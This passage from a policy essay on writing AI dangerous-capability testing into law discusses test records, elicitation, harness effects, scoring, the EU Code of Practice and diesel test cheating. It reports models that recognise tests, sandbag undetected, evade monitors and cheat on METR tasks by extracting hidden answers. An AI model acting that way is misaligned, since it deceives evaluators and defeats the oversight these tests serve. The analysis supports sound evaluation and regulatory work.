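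Selective reporting makes this worse. If a test is so noisy that a dangerous model passes it half the time, a developer that runs it five times has about a 97% chance of getting at least one pass. A duty to report "the result of a test" would let the developer report only that pass.

### What reviewers found in published reports

Even the leading companies' reports have often left readers in this position. Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He found that the companies usually did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, indicated safety, especially for biological and cyber risks. He also thought that their tests failed to draw out the models' full capabilities, and that they shared too little for outsiders to judge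 how far the tests fell short. One reviewer for the *AI Safety Index* similarly complained that companies usually omitted the reasoning connecting a test to the risk it was supposed to measure.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a broader 2026 review by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, examined 30 AI agents, products that carry out tasks with some independence, and found that the developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results. Many of these products run on other companies' models, so the figure overstates how often frontier developers fail to disclose such results.

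These reviews support the worry about hollow compliance only indirectly. Stein-Perlman's is one critic's judgement, and he studied the companies that disclosed most. More importantly, his review and the 2025 index describe voluntary reports that predate SB 53 and the EU's enforcement powers, when nobody could fine developers for what they published. A legal duty might improve the reports, or it might lead companies' lawyers to remove anything that could count as an admission.

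When reporting was still voluntary, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first model card, a short document on the model and its testing, about three weeks later. SB 53 now requires the report before or at the same time as release. An official can check this by comparing two dates, even if the report contains little detail.

The risk of false assurance is therefore a good reason not to treat a clean report as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to reject the duty to test. Without the duty, the quiz developer might have run no test, and officials would have had no record to question. The duty could leave officials worse off if they became less careful because a report existed, and whether they do depends largely on what the report contains.

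### Minimum contents for the record

Legislators can deal with the quiz developer by specifying what the record must contain while letting developers choose the test. Measure 7.3 of the Code of Practice is the most developed official example. Signatories must give the AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. They must describe how they ran and scored the tests, the tasks involved and how they elicited the model's abilities. They must also compare scores across model versions and test settings, and with human performance where applicable. For each relevant evaluation, they must supply at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs.

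The samples would quickly reveal the problem with the quiz. With refusals on 30 of 50 questions, the chance that five randomly sampled answers include no refusals is less than 1%. An expert who saw three refusals among the five would ask for the score without safeguards.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a similar list for public reports in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability. They developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report that follows STREAM describes which threat each test is relevant to, how the test was built and scored, which version of the model was tested and with what elicitation, and how the model performed. It also includes a point of comparison, such as the scores of human experts, and the developer's interpretation of the results. STREAM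 has no legal force, and its first version covers only chemical and biological tests.

A statute could contain a much shorter version:

*For each danger named in this Act, the developer shall record the model version tested, whether its safeguards were on, the tools and computing budget it had, the number of attempts and the result of each, and shall attach five outputs chosen at random.*

The quiz developer can comply with this clause without changing its test. Its record would now show a score of 36% for the public version with safeguards on, no tools and one attempt, with several refusals listed below. No competent reader would take that as evidence that the model is harmless. The clause would also stop the developer from running a test five times and reporting only the best run. The developer could still leave runs out of the record, but that would be a plain falsehood rather than a matter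 of interpretation.

### How far the reply brings method back

Critics can object that a list of required contents indirectly regulates how developers test. If the law requires developers to state what elicitation they used, they will feel obliged to use some.

A developer can truthfully write "elicitation: none" or "tools: none" and still satisfy the clause above, so those items govern only what it records, not how it tests. The requirement for random samples obliges it to keep logs, a small demand on method that any serious tester already meets. But Measure 7.3 also calls for a comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk with the model fully elicited. The developer can't answer "none" here, because it has to establish what the fully elicited model can do, and that requires testing in a certain way. The Code's separate clauses on elicitation place further demands on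 method.

Words such as "sufficient", "adequate" and "appropriate" also regulate how tests are done, but less visibly. If a developer must show that its computing budget was sufficient, for example, an official has to decide how much would have been enough. A legislature that wants only a fixed record should ask for numbers and facts without such adjectives.

Even then, the rule will have some influence on how developers test. When records use the same headings, officials can see, for example, that four developers tested with safeguards off and a fifth did not. Under a duty of reasonable care, or Article 55's "state of the art", that comparison would count against the fifth. This seems a benefit, because the records provide evidence for applying the open-ended standard, and what that standard expects can rise as practice improves without anyone rewriting the list. The effect is weaker where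 all the developers test badly.

The public does not need to see every detail, because accounts of how testers drew out a dangerous ability could help attackers. Under the Code, developers send the full report to the AI Office. California and New York allow developers to redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but require them to keep the unredacted information for five years. A confidential record can still keep officials from being falsely reassured, but the public then has to trust the officials' interpretation of it.

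New York may not need another statute to set minimum contents for test records. The RAISE Act lets the office that implements it, known as DIGIT, adopt regulations and consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. DIGIT already runs the state's portal for developers, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. It could plausibly use its power to adopt regulations to require a standard test record, and it could update the list of required contents far more easily than the legislature could.

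State senator Andrew Gounardes proposed a broader power in May 2026. His bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would require the office to adopt minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028 and review them every year. The standards would be meant to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". That purpose is broad enough to cover test methods and perhaps limits on results, as well as what goes into the record.

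## What a test can show when elicitation is incomplete

A developer can keep a complete and honest test record and still leave officials unsure whether its model is dangerous. If the model carries out a simulated attack, officials know it has that ability. But if it fails ten times, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have missed the prompts, tools or settings that would have brought it out. Officials should therefore read a test result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

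A single success shows that a model can take over a corporate network, but showing that it cannot would require ruling out every way of using it, including ways that nobody has thought of yet. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) expresses this difference in probabilities. If a test procedure gives a false alarm one time in twenty, a success that testers can reproduce multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 20. If the ability rarely appears under that procedure, a run of failures barely changes those odds.

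A successful run proves that a model has an ability only if the success is genuine. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a benchmark in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Testers can usually catch such errors by reading the log of a successful run and repeating the run. They have no equally simple way to check whether a model has an ability it never showed in testing.

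### Tools and settings

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

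The gap was wider at some levels of "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. At low effort, Astra scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the other. More effort did not always raise its score. With the setting at "none", Astra scored 35.2% with the Standard harness, twice its score at low effort.

A bigger budget would not have revealed the problem, because the run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000 and the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000. If the law had set a minimum spend for each test, a developer could have met it and still got the lower score.

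OpenAI had already found the cause in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long, so the model had to keep working out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead of cutting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI ran this comparison itself and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra point the same way.

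A model attacking a network of 20 machines has to remember what it has tried, just as it does in a puzzle game. AISI partly addresses this by having the model summarise its record when the record gets too long, but other testers may not. OpenAI investigated a disappointing puzzle score because it made the model look bad, but a developer has little reason to look for mistakes in the setup of a danger test, such as one for bioweapons, when a low score makes the model look safe.

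ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. The higher score matters more for judging danger, because an attacker can use whichever settings work best.

### Deciding what counts as a success

Testers can run a model well and still disagree about how to score it. In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. This is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same kind of harness. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task prohibited, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

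| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest. When METR discards the cheating attempts, the interval runs from less than two working days to almost six working years, because this leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

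None of the three treatments is obviously right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, although finding a flaw in a test environment is also a skill, and a relevant one if the danger is hacking. Someone who wants a lower bound has the most reason to use the 11.3 hours, or the 5 hours at the bottom of its interval.

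METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. If a law imposed extra duties on models with a time horizon above 40 hours, whether it covered GPT-5.6 Sol would depend on a scoring decision that the law's drafters might never have considered.

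### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead because the model detects that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness" and deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". A model can detect a test without sandbagging on it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured evaluation awareness in 12 models. The models were given 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would score 50%, and the models scored from 76% to 89%. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

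Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on what models notice by themselves, because they asked the models directly and assumed honest answers. Their measurement also depended on elicitation, since using questions chosen for one model could understate another model's awareness by up to eight percentage points.

Some models write, unprompted, about being evaluated. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, a testing organisation, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in Apollo's tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. A model may also recognise a test without writing about it.

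It is less clear whether recognising a test changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and others, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering internal signals linked to awareness of being tested changed the models' safety-related behaviour. Both findings could be right if models can act on this awareness but usually don't. Nayan and others, also cited in *A Calibrated Instrument*, found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

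A model's ability to recognise a test matters most directly when the test examines how the model chooses to behave, because the model could behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. One outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment (roughly, how well its conduct matches what its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. A law that requires evaluators to reach a verdict should therefore accept "inconclusive" as an answer, so that they are not pushed to claim more than they know.

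A model could lower its score on a capability test by failing on purpose, which is called sandbagging. AISI and its partners studied whether testers would notice in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform on tests, and a second team tried to identify which ones. The second team classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three models that had not been trained to underperform. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

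Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate, and these were trained to underperform. Taylor and colleagues say that such models may be harder to catch than a model that reasons openly about holding back. They also found that further training on the test task brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. Testers may therefore be able to undo sandbagging they cannot detect, if the developer lets them train the model. The result may not carry over to models that sandbag without being trained to.

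Anthropic says that its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 in internal use found no instances of sandbagging. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that when it pushed the model to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Astra is also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. Astra's ability to underperform undetected when its developer pushes it is not evidence that it sandbags unprompted.

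A monitor that finds no misbehaviour is reassuring only if it would have caught any that occurred. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic checked a random sample of 1,000 records from its dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging and refusals. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that Anthropic was relying on a sandbagging model to reveal its intention at least occasionally in its visible reasoning. He expects that to stop working when it matters most. METR has a similar worry about future models. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more concerned, since the model could have learned to evade detection.

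### Gains after release

Even if testers draw out everything a model can do on the day of its release, people may get more out of it a year later. Users and other companies keep improving the tools around a model, and anyone who holds its parameters can train it further. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed such improvements and estimated that matching most of them would have taken more than five times as much training computation. Where an improvement involved further training, this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

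Recent cases suggest that better tools can still raise a model's score substantially. ARC Prize's official score for Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 was 30.16%. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, then reported 99.95% for the same model with its own harness. This is a vendor's claim about its own product. The two scores may also come from different sets of games, which could explain part of the gap, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% officially. NVIDIA reported a perfect score on all 25 public games with an agent system it had originally used to write high-performance code.

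Taylor and colleagues found that a little further training on the test task sometimes raised the scores of models that had not been sandbagging. This made the sandbagging models harder to identify. It also shows that an ordinary test can understate a model's abilities even when the model is not sandbagging.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so the test before release has to account for everything that users will later build around it. That test therefore needs a larger allowance for later capability gains than the test of a model that stays on its developer's servers.

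### What the number of attempts can prove

Repeating a test reduces one source of error, which is luck. If a model succeeds in a share p of attempts, the chance that it fails all n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 34% chance of failing all three attempts and looking incapable, but about a 3% chance of failing all ten.

| Attempts | Chance of missing a model that succeeds 30% of the time | 10% of the time | 1% of the time | Highest success rate compatible with no successes (95% confidence) |
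|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 73% | 97% | 63% |
| 10 | 3% | 35% | 90% | 26% |
| 30 | Under 0.01% | 4% | 74% | 10% |
| 300 | Practically zero | Practically zero | 5% | 1% |

The right-hand column gives the success rate p at which there is a 5% probability that all n attempts fail, found by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When n is large, p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is slightly too high when n is small. For ten attempts it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.

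A run on AISI's simulated corporate network cost about $85, so 300 attempts would cost roughly $25,500, which frontier developers can easily afford. A 1% success rate can be worth looking for because attackers can also repeat their attempts. At the same price, they would pay about $8,500 on average for each success, as long as nobody noticed the failures.

All these figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the set-up stays the same. The success rate depends on both the model and the set-up. Kaur makes this point about harm rates, which depend on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat testers have in mind and how they choose samples. If a model fails all 300 attempts on a harness that erases its reasoning after every move, testers can conclude that it succeeds less than 1% of the time on that harness. The same model might succeed in most attempts on a better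 harness, and 3,000 more attempts on the bad one would not reveal that.

Sandbagging violates the assumption that attempts are independent. If a model detects the test and deliberately fails, 300 failures may all have the same cause, in which case testers learn little more from them than from a single attempt.

The formula also doesn't measure how well the task represents real threats. Three hundred attempts at one simulated network show how the model performs on that network. The model may get stuck there on a peculiarity of one machine but do well on other networks, and a real attacker can look for the easiest target. Thirty attempts on each of ten networks would give more evidence about the danger, though less about any one network.

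Kaur calculates how much more testers can gain from better elicitation than from repetition. Suppose that one red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. Now suppose that testers use a fixed set of prompts, and that a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to one in 2,000. They would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer to lower the odds as much. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a law which only raises the number of attempts will often require more repetition when better elicitation would reveal more.

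### The case that testing is too immature

Some critics therefore conclude that the law should not yet attach consequences to test results. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that evaluation is widely considered an immature science, or even an art, and that nobody yet knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive. Small changes to a prompt can change a score significantly. Nobody can list in advance every way a model could cause harm. AISI itself said in 2024 that evaluations cannot currently serve as a "certification" that a system is safe.

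Caban adds that errors compound. If a test loses 30% of its validity because the tasks are poorly chosen, 20% because the simulated surroundings are unrealistic, and 25% because the scoring is unreliable, at most 42% is left. He presents the multiplication as a heuristic, not a proven law. He also cites a study that found flawed tasks in 7 of 10 popular agent benchmarks.

Testing for rare harms is difficult partly for mathematical reasons. Suppose regulators want to know whether a model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 prompts or once in 200,000. By Kaur's formula, even 100,000 harmless answers would not halve the odds that the higher rate is the true one. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

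On this view, giving test scores a legal role would do harm. Experts treat these scores with caution, but once a score is in a statute, a company can cite it in court and a minister can cite it at a press conference. The law would also steer effort towards whatever the test measures.

The argument is convincing about clean results but much weaker about successes, since most of the problems that critics list make testers miss abilities. Some do produce false successes, as the idle airline agents show, but testers can investigate a success. The critics' own claims are also less absolute than the argument others build on them. Caban says that evaluating agents is not worthless, and Kaur finds that benchmarks work well for common harms. For example, if a model gives 520 harmless answers, the odds that its rate of harmful answers is 1% rather than 0.5% fall to about a fourteenth of what they were.

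### Catching dangerous models with a lower bound

Defenders of legal testing reply that a lower bound is enough to catch some dangerous models. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on AISI's network. That result was a warning even though nobody knew the model's true success rate, and better elicitation could only have made it more alarming.

To catch dangerous models that a test would otherwise miss, a regulator can set the test's threshold below the success rate it considers dangerous. Suppose it considers a 50% success rate seriously dangerous and expects that better elicitation could triple the rate it measures. It would then set the threshold at one in six. Five failures in a row show with 95% confidence that a model's measured rate is below a half. Showing that the rate is below a sixth takes 17 failures in a row, which still costs less than $1,500 at $85 an attempt.

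The size of the margin is hard to choose. In the ARC-AGI-3 results, a better harness multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 2.9, Claude Opus 5's by 3.3 and Astra's score at low effort by 5.6. A threefold margin would have been enough only for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are puzzle scores, and the multiple could be quite different for hacking or biology. Multiplying the score also fails if a weak set-up hides the ability completely, because the score is then zero and stays zero at any multiple.

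Regulators can avoid that last problem by building the margin into the task instead, setting the threshold at partial completion. On AISI's 32-step network attack, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, so it would have crossed a threshold set at an average of 15 before Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. The drawback is that the developer of Opus 4.6 would have faced extra duties for a model that had not taken over the network. That seems acceptable if crossing the threshold triggers a duty to notify a regulator and test further, but hard to justify if it triggers a ban.

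Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's view that a model which fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, while a model which passes is not necessarily dangerous. This seems to contradict the lower-bound argument, but Righetti has in mind tests that are much easier than the dangerous task itself, such as answering questions about biology. If a model really cannot answer the questions, it probably cannot guide someone through making a weapon. But a model may also fail because it refuses the questions or has lost access to its own reasoning, so the inference still depends on elicitation.

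### Legal uses of an incomplete test

If the critics are right, a legislature can still require developers to test their models and hand over the records, since no penalty or permission then depends on the score. It should not make release, exemption or fines depend on the result. The lower-bound argument supports a stronger law, in which a success triggers further duties:

*If the model completes the simulated attack in any attempt, the developer shall notify the regulator within 72 hours and shall not release the model until it has tested its safeguards against that attack. The developer may not rely on the absence of such an attempt as proof that the model lacks the ability.*

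This clause does not need perfect elicitation. A test with weak elicitation will miss some models capable of the attack, but a model that triggers the clause has completed the attack, barring errors that testers can check for in the logs.

A clean result with a reasonable margin could justify lighter duties for a limited time, such as excusing the developer from an expensive trial with human participants. It cannot support a certificate of safety or immunity from lawsuits. In court it would be some evidence that the developer took care, and its weight should depend on how hard the testers tried, as shown by the record of their tools, settings and attempts.

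The effect of incomplete elicitation also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, in which case any ability the testers miss works in the developer's favour. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". If that demand is taken strictly, no capability test available today could meet it alone. A trigger divides the burden. The developer does not have to prove at the outset that its model is harmless, but once the model succeeds in a test, the developer must show that its safeguards can deal with the attack.

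Like a duty to disclose test results, a trigger based on those results rewards developers that search less thoroughly for dangers. Unless developers are required to search thoroughly, or the tester gains nothing by missing a danger, the trigger would mostly apply to the companies that test carefully.

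## Writing test methods into law

Lawmakers who want developers to search thoroughly for dangers can specify how to test for them. They can name a test in the statute, cite a dated edition of a published technical standard, require methods that reflect "the state of the art", or let a government agency write and revise the protocol.

| Way to prescribe a method | Who updates it | How fast | Can a developer know in advance what to do? |
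|---|---|---|---|
| Test named in the statute | The legislature | Often years | Yes, exactly |
| Dated technical standard | A standards body, and then whoever adopts the new edition into law | Usually years | Yes, once the standard exists |
| "State of the art" | Nobody, because the meaning shifts as research advances | At once | Only roughly |
| Agency protocol | The agency | Weeks to months | Yes, if the agency publishes it |

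A statute can cite a technical standard with or without a date. If it cites the 2027 edition, developers can read what the law requires, but the 2028 edition has no legal force until someone updates the citation. If it gives no date, the newest edition applies automatically, so a private standards body can change developers' legal duties without a vote by elected officials.

### How named tests age

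In July 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 very hard mathematics problems on which the best score was then about 5%. About 14 months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer separates the leading models. Under the costs assumed in the earlier comparison, a prescribed method has to last about 20 months to be as cheap as an open-ended standard.

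The two scores also come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set of 43 problems, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A statute that named the 2025 version would still require developers to use the faulty problems.

METR's software tasks also reached their limit in 2026. In May, METR said that its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours. Officials who relied on this test could not have compared models beyond that point.

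OpenAI audited 138 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Verified test set that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions, The Decoder reported. That is about 82 tasks, or a sixth of the full set. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the tasks in training. Flawed checks lower a model's score and prior exposure raises it, so nobody can tell from the score alone which error is larger.

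None of these three tests measures dangerous capabilities, but AISI's cyber ranges, which do, have become outdated about as fast. Models solved one of them, "Zero Energy", sooner than its builders had predicted. Success on a saturated range can still trigger further duties, but officials cannot use it to tell which of two new models is more dangerous, and a developer that ran only the test named in the law would learn very little.

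### Europe's missing technical standard

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already mentions "standardised protocols". A harmonised standard is a European standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. A developer that follows one is legally presumed to meet the obligations it covers, and Article 40 extends this presumption to general-purpose models. A harmonised standard for dangerous-capability tests would therefore give developers a definite way to comply.

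The EU's progress on AI standards has been slow. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025), two of Europe's official standards bodies, adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to have key standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission will review the first standards after CEN and CENELEC publish them, then decide whether to list them in the Official Journal.

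The request behind this work concerns high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act. For general-purpose models, the Commission is delaying the launch of technical standards so that it can first test the Code of Practice, according to MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. The delay is defensible, because a standard written a few years ago might well have prescribed capture-the-flag puzzles, which AISI has since found too unrealistic on their own. But the delay leaves developers with the Code, whose wording is much less definite than a standard's would be.

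### What the Code says about method

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out its requirements for test methods mainly in Measure 3.2 and two parts of an appendix.

Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", using methods that suit the model and the risk. It lists question sets, red-teaming, uplift studies and simulations as examples, but does not require any particular one. It also requires some open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour without a fixed script. An official can check from the test record whether a developer did any open-ended testing.

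The meaning of "state of the art" is harder to determine. The Code's glossary defines it as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". For high-risk systems, the European Commission's request to the standards bodies uses the phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art". A developer can find out what is generally acknowledged by reading its competitors' reports and the established literature, but the forefront might be a technique in last month's paper that no competitor has adopted yet. Under the Code's "purposive interpretation", signatories are also to read every clause in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. This helps the text remain applicable as technology changes, but makes it harder for a developer to rely on the exact words.

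Appendix 3.1 requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result is accurate in the test setting, and external validity if the result is a good guide to what the model does elsewhere. Reproducibility means that other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

External validity is the hardest of these to achieve. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who was a vice-chair of one of the working groups behind the Code, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

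If officials read the external validity requirement strictly, perhaps nobody could meet it. But the glossary allows a developer to show external validity by, for example, documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. Developers can fulfil a duty to document these differences, and officials can check that they have.

### Matching the attacker

Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, such as sandbagging. Examples include computing time, tools, prompts and further training. At a minimum, testers must match the way people are expected to use the model, including the software around it, and "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk scenario.

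This second requirement looks firmer than "state of the art", because what attackers can do is a question of fact. If criminals routinely retrain a model to remove its refusals, a developer that tested only with ordinary prompts has not met it. The requirement also automatically becomes stricter as attackers improve.

The developer writes the risk scenario, and so chooses the attacker its testing must match. Suppose one company's scenario describes a lone amateur using a chat window, and another's describes a criminal group that retrains models and builds its own tools. The first company needs only to try some good prompts to match its attacker, while the second needs an engineering team. Both have followed the wording of Appendix 3.2. To object, the AI Office would have to argue that the first company's scenario was not "appropriate", the word the Code uses elsewhere to govern scenarios.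 Even if both companies chose the same criminal group, neither could be sure what the group can do, because criminals do not publish their methods.

The duty to match misuse actors is an open-ended standard, so an outsider cannot check compliance without first judging which attackers the developer should have considered.

The drafters could have made it more definite, and their own glossary contains a model for doing so. For the separate purpose of protecting models from theft, Samwald and colleagues define "non-state external threats" as attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. A law could use the same idea for elicitation:

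*For each cyberattack test, the developer shall provide at least ten experienced security professionals, three months and €1 million.*

An official could check compliance with this clause from staff records and invoices. The clause should also last longer than a requirement to run a named test, because it specifies people and money but leaves the technique open. The budget is generous for this kind of work. At $85 a run, a million dollars would pay for over 11,000 attempts at AISI's 32-step network attack. But resources do not guarantee skill. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored higher on the cheaper of its two ARC-AGI-3 runs. The clause would rule out a minimal effort, but it would still need to be backed by something like the Code's open-ended duty.

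### What developers report about elicitation

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' published practices with Appendix 3.2. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported using several of the techniques. The entry for each of the other five, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, is "Not Mentioned".

Anthropic's reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the most specific. For biological, chemical and nuclear risks, Anthropic tested versions of the model without safeguards and revised its prompts after studying failures. OpenAI said it used such versions of GPT-5 where relevant, but its report did not specify which tests. Google DeepMind described giving Gemini 2.5 Pro tools, repeated attempts and software that lets it reason and reflect in steps.

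The comparison shows a problem with defining the state of the art by what leading developers do, because their practices differ. It is weak evidence on whether the other five companies broke the law. A company may use a technique without reporting it, and some of the models came out before Article 55 took effect in August 2025. Meta also never signed the Code.

OpenAI counted a hacking puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts worked, while Google DeepMind made between 10 and 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. If a model solves a puzzle 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 46% with 12 attempts and 92% with 50. A developer that made 12 attempts could cite OpenAI's practice, and a regulator that wanted 50 could cite Google DeepMind's. Appendix 3.2 does not settle which is right, but a rule could easily fix the number of attempts.

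### Diesel engines that passed the test

A definite, published procedure creates a different problem, because a firm that knows what inspectors will measure can prepare only for that. Coglianese and Nash's *The Law of the Test* (2017) traces how this happened in US diesel emissions regulation.

In the 1990s, heavy truck engines had to meet an emissions limit in a laboratory test that averaged emissions across more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. Manufacturers programmed their engines to meet the limit under those conditions, then switch to settings that saved fuel and polluted more after some time on the open road.

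In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash put the excess at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued in 1998, and the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million.

Volkswagen later did much the same thing, undetected for nearly seven years. Resources' *Measuring Fuel Economy and Emissions* explains that some of its diesel engines could not meet the strict US limits without losing performance, so the company installed a device that beat the test. The cars met the limit when connected to laboratory monitors but emitted more than 40 times the permitted level on the road. Coglianese and Nash argue that the EPA could readily have anticipated this, given what the truck makers had done.

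AI developers could face a similar temptation. A model that is good at finding flaws in software is useful to both programmers and hackers, so removing that skill may make the product worse. If a statute specified a public set of 50 questions, a developer could train its model to fail those 50 while leaving the rest of its knowledge intact. A model may also behave differently without any instruction from its developer if it recognises that it is being tested.

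The diesel cases are limited evidence. They come from one industry, and scandals do not show how many firms complied honestly. They also involved emissions limits that firms could choose how to meet, whereas a law can prescribe a test method for AI without limiting the results. A developer gains little by gaming a test whose result has no consequences, but has much more reason to evade it if a bad result brings extra duties or a delay.

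*The Law of the Test* recommends constant vigilance and less enthusiasm for performance standards, but does not call for abandoning them. For AI, a legislature could pair any fixed test with a ban on tampering:

*No developer shall train or configure a model to perform worse in a required test than it would in use.*

A regulator could check for this by writing new tasks of the same kind and difficulty. If a model solved 2 of 50 published tasks and 30 of 50 new ones, luck could not plausibly explain the gap. The regulator would still have to show that the developer caused the gap on purpose. For this reason, many evaluators prefer to keep the tasks secret.

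### The classified American benchmark

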